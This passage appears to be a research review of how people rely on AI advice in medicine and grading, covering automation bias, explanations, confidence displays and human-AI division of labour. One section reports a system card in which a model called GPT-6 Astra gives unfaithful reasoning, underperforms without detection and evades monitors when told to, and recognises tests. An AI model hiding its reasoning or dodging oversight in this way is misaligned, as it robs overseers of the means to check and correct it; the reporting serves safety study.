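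The general version uses four scores. $R$ is the ideal user's score and $R_\varnothing$ is the better of the two scores from always following one party, so $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ is the most that anyone can gain by combining them. $R^m(\gamma)$ is the best score possible for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, and $B$ is the real person's score. Then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m(\gamma) - B}{\Delta}$$

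In the example, $R$ is 75, $R_\varnothing$ is 60, and $\Delta$ is 15. The person who gets 65 has a reliance loss of zero and a discrimination loss of 10/15, or 67%.

The two losses call for different remedies. Telling someone to trust the AI more or less would not help her if she misjudges when to follow it. Guo and colleagues applied this distinction when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI. Bansal's team had suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more.

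A second reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from their answers, so no display could have helped them much. Participants who were told the AI's overall accuracy still lost less to misreading than those who saw a heatmap of important words. It isn't obvious why, since the accuracy figure is the same for every review.

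The ideal user's score is hard to calculate when every case is different, because nobody can count how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat each recorded outcome as something the ideal user could have predicted from the case, so the estimates include some of the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. As a check, the researchers grouped similar cases together, which gives a lower estimate, and reached the same conclusions.

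### Relying too little

Under-reliance can make it impossible for a person to improve on the AI at all. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, prove this for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, overruling it can help only in the remaining $1-a$. Each time the person overrules a right answer, she cancels one of those gains. Once she overrules the AI in more than

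$$2(1-a)$$

of all cases, the pair must do worse than the AI, whichever cases she picks. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 20% of cases. For one that is right 99% of the time, it is 2%, so a radiologist who overrules 21 labels in 1,000 has already lost. There is no similar limit on following. If she overrules a single label in 1,000 and that label is wrong, she has beaten the AI.

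A person who can't tell right advice from wrong should follow an AI as often as possible if it does better than chance. If the AI is right 70% of the time and she follows half of its answers at random, she will be right 50% of the time. If she follows 90% of them, she will be right 66% of the time. A new display could therefore raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often, even though they would catch fewer of its errors. Researchers who report only accuracy would miss this, so Schoeffer and colleagues want them to report reliance as well.

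*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians that looks like a case of under-reliance. Some of the physicians were given a language model, and the others had only their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% interval 2 to 30). The physicians who had the model seem to have made little use of its good answers. They may also have missed its best answers because they asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

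People may overrule good advice because they trust their own ability, have seen the system fail, or regard a machine as inferior. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. Medical Economics reports that it appears in roughly 75% of studies on the topic, even after people learn that the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The 75% figure doesn't show how many people are averse or how much the aversion harms their decisions. Experts also have better reasons than novices to overrule an algorithm, because they more often have relevant information that it lacks.

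### Experts given wrong advice

Experiments that plant errors in an AI's advice measure over-reliance directly. A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi ran one in Pakistan in 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the experiment had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

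| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six patients, so if the errors did not lower reasoning scores for the three patients whose advice was unchanged, scores fell by about 28 points for the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall was probably larger among those who did.

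The training did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice, but it is less clear that they showed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better judgment or the available evidence. The abstract reports no diagnoses from before the physicians saw the advice, so it does not show how many abandoned a correct one. ChatGPT was wrong in half of the cases, probably far more often than the physicians had reason to expect. A physician with no firm view who followed a plausible recommendation from a usually good system may have chosen reasonably, even though the recommendation was wrong.

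The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

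Physicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that, in a trial, a classifier did little better than chance at telling from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's advice wholesale, but the classifier would also have done poorly if they had ignored good advice.

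Much medical advice is a number, which people can follow partway. Pathologists, for example, estimate what percentage of the cells in a stained tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine use. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this task in an online experiment with medical professionals to measure automation bias and *anchoring*, the pull of a suggested number on a person's own estimate. In a 2024 paper on the same task, Emely Rosbach and colleagues reported that AI advice improved the estimates of 28 pathology experts overall, but with an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate.

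A rate like this can seem large or small depending on the denominator. In the knee study, radiologists gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice 21 times. That is 1.4% of all their judgments, but 9% of the judgments in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

The physicians who followed ChatGPT may have lacked the evidence to do better, but the teachers in a Greek experiment had all the evidence they needed. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and 5 was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from a colleague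 or from an AI. The table gives the average distance between the teacher's own mark and the fair one.

| | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient mark (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the proposed mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the teachers' error by 0.30 points after adjustment, or 22%. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The work and the proposed mark were identical under both labels, so the extra error cannot be a sensible response to better information. Most of the error had nothing to do with AI, though, since the teachers removed only about half of the three-point mistake even when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's.

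The teachers also rated the AI lower than the colleague for ability, fairness and other qualities, yet left more of its harsh error in place. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict mark makes an AI seem competent. Their analysis links the effect mainly to how able the teachers thought the AI was, but the teachers gave those ratings after entering their marks. Silicon Canals points out that someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source well.

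The result does not fit the simple account that experts distrust algorithms. The effect was statistically significant among teachers who considered themselves good with technology but not among the others, though the intervals for some of these groups overlap. Each teacher marked only one exercise in a short survey, so the result may not generalize well to real marking sessions with deadlines. Every proposed mark was also wrong, so the experiment could not detect under-reliance, which would involve teachers rejecting a correct mark.

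### Using the AI's confidence

Teachers can check an AI's marking against an answer key, but radiologists often have no equivalent. The most obvious cue to whether an AI is right is its stated confidence. This cue helps only if the confidence is calibrated and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and if the person knows how accurate their own judgments are.

An AI's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help a person decide when to rely on it. Suppose a radiologist is right on 75% of scans, whatever their type. One AI is right on 80 scans in 100 and reports 80% confidence on every scan. It is perfectly calibrated, but because its confidence never varies, the best she can do is always follow it and get 80 right. A second AI is right on only 79. It reports 95% confidence on 60 scans and is right on 57 of them, and it reports 55% confidence on the other 40 and is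 right on 22. If she follows it on the first 60 and relies on her own judgment for the rest, she gets 57 + 30 = 87 right. Researchers call the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*, and here it more than makes up for the second AI's lower accuracy.

Calibration still matters because the radiologist has to compare the AI's confidence with her own. If the second AI reported 60% on the scans where it is right 95% of the time, it would still rank its answers well. But a radiologist who believed that figure would rely on her own judgment for every scan and get 75 right.

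She can lose the benefit just as easily by misjudging herself. If she thinks she is right only half the time, she will follow the second AI on every scan and get 79 right. If she thinks she is right 97% of the time, she will never follow it and get 75 right. People find it hard to judge their own part in a joint decision. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise, second-year medical students working with a chatbot did not reliably tell when its influence helped them and when it harmed them.

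Language models add a further difficulty because they often give no numerical confidence, so users have to infer it from the text. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an answer deserves, but found no study that tested directly whether this increases automation bias. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with how likely people thought those answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer answers made them more confident even when those answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

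Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a numerical display could protect physicians from wrong advice. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups. All the physicians diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each patient, an accuracy rating shown in red, amber or green. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

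The physicians with the display scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the harm that wrong advice did in the first trial. The two parts of the display address different losses. The benchmark figure is the same for every patient, so it mainly affects how often a physician follows the AI, while the traffic light varies by patient and could help her choose when to follow it. Because every physician in the second group saw both, the trial cannot show which part helped. The reported result combines all six patients, so the physicians may have caught more wrong recommendations, made better use of right ones, or both.

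Besides changing the physicians' attention, the display gave them the opinions of three other models. Planted errors are therefore an easy test for it, because a researcher wrote them into ChatGPT's answers and the other models had no particular reason to share them. The other models might share errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. Shi and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between two AI models than between people and AI, so the light could turn green on some of the cases where a physician most needs a warning. A hospital would want to test the display on ChatGPT's own mistakes before relying on it.

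## Explanations and visible reasoning

The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' second trial rated ChatGPT's answers but gave no reasons. Regulators and many researchers have hoped that reasons would help more. An opaque AI gives a radiologist a label without the reasons for it. If an explanation supplied those reasons, she could check them and reject the labels that rest on bad ones. Explanations should then raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate.

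This argument depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the explanation reflects what the AI actually did, that the radiologist can check it with less work than reading the scan herself, and that she does check it.

### Faithful and unfaithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. For medical images, a common explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that contributed most to the answer. Software usually computes the map after the AI has answered, and the map only approximates what the AI did. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that some heat maps change substantially when the image changes slightly, and that others highlight a broad region instead of a precise feature.

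A written explanation can be even less connected to the computation behind an answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used a neural network to classify skin photographs as melanoma or harmless moles, and a different model, GPT-4V, to write reasons for the network's answers. When the network mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. GPT-4V had written the text to support the network's answer, so the text could not expose the mistake.

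An unfaithful explanation can also hide a fault that a faithful one would reveal. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias (described in Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*).

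However, a faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful. A printout of every weight in a network would be perfectly faithful, but a radiologist couldn't use it. Fok and Weld (2023) report in *In Search of Verifiability* that studies have found no significant difference between the decisions people make with models simple enough to interpret directly and those they make with black-box models that have explanations added afterwards.

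### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check it in seconds without knowing how the AI found it. A quotation can similarly help with a factual question. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the sentence from a trusted source that states this, the reader can confirm the answer by reading one line.

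A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Let $T$ be the time a task takes without help, $k$ the time it takes to check the AI's answer, and $a$ the share of answers that are right. Someone who checks every answer and redoes only the wrong ones spends an average of

$$k + (1-a)T$$

per task. Checking therefore saves time only if $k < aT$. If a maze takes ten minutes to solve and one minute to check, and the AI is right 80% of the time, the average falls from ten minutes to three.

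A heat map on a mammogram saves the radiologist much less work. It can direct her to a spot she had overlooked, but she still has to judge whether the spot is cancer. If the AI labels the scan "clear", no single region can confirm the label, so she has to read the whole image. Fok and Weld point out a similar asymmetry in the maze, where a valid path proves that there is a way through but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none.

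Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 80% of the time. Her AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise every right answer. If she accepts those and classifies the other images herself, her accuracy rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 82%.

An explanation that can't confirm an answer may still reveal a blunder, as when a heat map for lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help only occasionally. An AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons. It is also sometimes right for bad reasons, so a doctor who rejects every badly explained answer will reject some correct ones. Even when she is right to reject an answer, she has to start over.

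To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. In the five where they judge that the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to produce this result without an explanation. This pattern is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. Tasks with checkable answers may also suit human-AI pairs for other reasons.

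### Whether people check

People may not examine an explanation even when they could. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a given percentage. Participants also saw answers from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, along with either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Some of the lists contained visible mistakes, such as avocados and bacon where the plate held apples and beets. Participants preferred and trusted the lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the pictures.

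Other participants, who had to predict the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions, preferred the pictures. Buçinca and colleagues argue that prediction tasks make people attend to explanations that they might ignore in real work. So a hospital can't choose a display by asking doctors which one they like, or by testing whether they can predict the AI's answers.

In early experiments where explanations improved decisions, the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the AI more would have helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The human-AI pairs outperformed both the person and the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

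In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in hospital patients from short case descriptions that included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to AHRQ, a US government healthcare quality agency, clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and three of the cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

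Healthcare Dive reports that the normal model improved the clinicians' accuracy and that explanations improved it further. The biased model reduced their accuracy, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. Each clinician saw only three biased cases, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

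### Newer experiments

Xu and colleagues tested more persuasive explanations by asking 623 members of the public to judge 12 photographs of skin, both with and without the AI, which was right on ten of them. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The table shows how much the AI changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
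|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. Compared with showing confidence alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. They helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If those effects held, written explanations would do worse than confidence alone for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might do less harm.

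They also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong answers from the AI barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. But without help the physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Medical students followed the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that experience offers some protection.

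In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the verifiability account, because what someone can verify depends on her knowledge. Physicians may still not need written explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with them and by about 26 points with only the answer and its confidence score, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

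The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and images. Some worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

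Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, but their data support this only in part. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the brief text around it was correct. The reasoning therefore did not help radiologists reject more errors than a plain diagnosis did. Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did worse than either group, adopting a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

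The instruction to reason step by step also raised GPT-4's own accuracy from 75% to 80% of the cases. That one extra correct case in 20 could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. A hospital might still want the step-by-step version, but perhaps for its better diagnoses rather than its visible reasoning.

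Smaller studies also show mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only about one study in six as having a low risk of bias.

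An explanation can occasionally help even when the AI's answer is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) found that some people who had misread a radiology report corrected themselves after seeing the explanation for an AI's wrong prediction. Practice may matter too, since Berger and colleagues found that explanations seem to help mainly when people also learn whether their answers were right.

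### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. People can use it to check an answer or to monitor the model. To check a calculation, a reader only needs the steps to be correct, even if the model reached its answer in another way. Monitoring instead requires the written reasoning to reflect why the model acted as it did. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model failed a safety test on purpose. An unfaithful chain of thought would mislead her, and she may have nothing else to compare it with.

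Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does but the hint never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause. OpenAI ran such tests for the system card of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. One set used health questions with a patient's opinion as the hint. The hint shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of it. A doctor who read that rationale might mistake it for an independent second opinion when the patient's belief had influenced it. However, the hint was mentioned more often in Astra's final answers than in those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

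OpenAI also measured *monitorability*, or how well one model can detect what another did. The score depends on the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches and the share of innocent behaviour it clears. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Highly destructive actions are usually visible without the chain of thought, but deliberate underperformance can look like an honest mistake.

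OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter or empty chains of thought, and in several tests the gap largely closed when the two models' chains were equally long. Astra can also do more without a chain of thought. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Monitors therefore have less text to read, even if the model is not hiding anything.

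Astra could also evade monitors when testers told it to. It could deliberately underperform without being detected, and in one test it sometimes shortened its reasoning just because the testers had mentioned a monitor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long written reasoning may remain easier to monitor.

OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. But monitorability also fell in tests without such instructions. The evidence of better behaviour is also limited because Astra often recognises tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed.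 Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model. Apollo also had to compare Astra with an older model because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". Some safety experts now worry about *looped Transformers*, a design used in Astra that can run the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but is still looking for the cause.

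### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research tries to understand a network from its internal computations. One approach is to monitor activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. For example, a small classifier might learn to recognize the patterns of activations that occur when a mammogram AI relies on a scanner mark instead of the tissue. This could work even if the AI writes no reasoning. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, but says there is real uncertainty about whether these alternatives will preserve confidence in its monitoring.

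A clinic would have to test an activation monitor from outside, as it would test any other AI. Suppose a mammogram AI relies on the scanner mark in 20 of 1,000 scans. The monitor flags 16 of those 20 and 49 (5%) of the other 980, so only about a quarter of its 65 flags are correct. The monitor could still be useful if the clinic sends those 65 scans to a second radiologist. But the 935 unflagged scans include four where the AI relied on the mark, and may include scans that the AI misread for other reasons.

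Interpretability is better suited to engineers than to a radiologist with a patient waiting. Fok and Weld likewise expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing models than for individual decisions. Engineers can compare explanations across thousands of scans, look for a recurring fault and design a test to confirm it. They could then repair the fault or tell the radiologist which scans to distrust, so she could benefit without reading any explanations herself. In the bird experiment described earlier, a short warning about the species the AI often confused was enough to help people correct its labels.

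## Ways of dividing the decision between human and AI

A warning about an AI's known errors helps a radiologist choose between its answer and her own. A clinic can also decide who looks at a case first, which cases reach a person, and what that person may do about the AI's output. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) trace most arrangements to three basic ones: the AI informs a person's decision, a rule merges two predictions, or each case goes to either the person or the AI. The main designs in use are variants of these three, plus two for AI systems that take actions as well as give answers.

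| Design | What the person sees | When the AI's output takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The case and the AI's answer together | If she adopts it |
| Judgment first | The case, then the AI's answer | If she changes her mind |
| Second reader | The case only; someone else settles disagreements | If it matches her answer or wins the arbitration |
| Deferral | Only the cases that the AI passes on | At once, on every case it keeps |
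| Shortlist | The case and a few possible answers | At once, by ruling out the other answers |
| Approval or veto | A proposed action | Once she approves, or unless she objects |
| Supervision | The system at work | At once, until she stops it |

### Advice before or after the person's judgment

Most decision-support software shows its answer along with the case. This works well for catching oversights, because a radiologist who would have missed a faint spot can look again where the software marked it. It works less well for catching the AI's own errors, since a wrong label may shape what she sees. To catch such an error, she has to examine the scan as if the label weren't there, and the clinic can't tell whether she does, because nobody recorded her independent judgment.

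If she commits to an answer before she sees the AI's, the clinic has a record of her unaided answer, and she has her own view to weigh against the AI's label if it is wrong. This takes longer, and people may stick to their first answer, as the knee radiologists usually did.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion as one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that chooses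 a display by its doctors' votes may end up with one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

In skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, people deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer first. Columbia University reports that this held even for physicians, and that deference was particularly strong when written explanations came first.

However, deferring more is not always worse. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, then pasted in their answers and received GPT-4's analysis. For both groups, GPT-4 also compared the two opinions.

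| | Average diagnostic score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between seeing the AI first and judging first could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. Judging first also did not help in a trial of cardiac auscultation (listening to the heart).

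Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers influenced GPT-4. All three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's supposedly independent list in 3% of sampled cases when GPT-4 went first, and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answer, despite instructions to disregard it. Because a second opinion adds little if it repeats the first, hospitals can give the model only the case and store its answer until the physician has given hers.

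Which order is better depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that with advice first, a radiologist catches 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its right answers. If she judges first, she catches 60% but wrongly overrides 8%. By the joint error formula, the results for 1,000 scans are:

| AI error rate | Wrong reports, advice first | Wrong reports, judgment first |
|---|---|---|
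| 20% | 156 | 144 |
| 5% | 54 | 96 |

Judging first protects her from a poor AI but costs her some of the benefit of a good one.

### The AI as an independent second reader

In one design, a radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's label, so the label can't mislead her. The AI reads the same scan separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second radiologist decides.

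Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read the same 1,000 scans. Both are right on 880, only the radiologist is right on 50, only the AI is right on 50, and both are wrong on 20, so each alone is right on 930. A second radiologist then decides the 100 scans on which they disagree. If she decides 80 of them correctly, the final reports are right on 960. If she does no better than a coin toss, they are right on 930, which is no improvement on the first radiologist or the AI alone.

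The arbiter never sees the 20 errors that the radiologist and the AI share, so this design depends on the two making different mistakes and on the arbiter being good at the cases on which they disagree. The arbiter also needs to judge the scan without being swayed by who gave which answer. The teachers in the Greek experiment corrected a harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI, so a clinic might hide which answer is the AI's.

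A formula could replace the arbiter. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that multiplies the AI's probability for each possible answer by how often the person gives her answer when that possibility is true. Say the AI puts the chance of cancer at 30%, and the radiologist calls the scan cancerous. From past cases, the clinic knows that she says "cancer" for 90% of scans with cancer and 10% of healthy ones. The combined probability is

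$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 79\%$$

The calculation assumes that the human's and the AI's judgements are independent given the truth, which is false if the same tumours are hard for both. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption breaks down as the AI approaches the best possible predictor, so the combined probability becomes less and less calibrated.

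### Breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The randomised Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed two readers. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas. The AI therefore both advised radiologists before they decided and determined how many of them read each scan.

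The comparison group had standard double reading. Hernström and colleagues reported the detection and workload results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported the *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
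| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in that group, but the ratio between the groups (0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.18) is compatible with no difference or a modest increase. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse, and the upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, falls just below that. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that this procedure can replace double reading than that it prevents interval cancers.

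The higher sensitivity mentioned earlier (80.5% against 73.8%) also needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total. Some of these 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping her. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would be the most direct test of whether the extra detections help.

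The trial also didn't isolate the reason for the improvement. The scores may have sent the right scans to a second reader, or the marks may have helped each reader find more tumours. A group whose radiologists saw the marks but always worked in pairs would have helped to separate these explanations. The trial didn't test the AI without radiologists either. It took place in one region of Sweden with one AI product and experienced readers, so a clinic with different equipment or less experienced staff would need its own evidence.

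### Deferral

Under *deferral*, the AI decides some cases by itself and passes the others to a person. Online platforms moderate content this way, with software removing obvious violations and moderators judging the rest. In the simplest version, called *rejection learning*, the AI passes on a case when its confidence falls below a fixed level.

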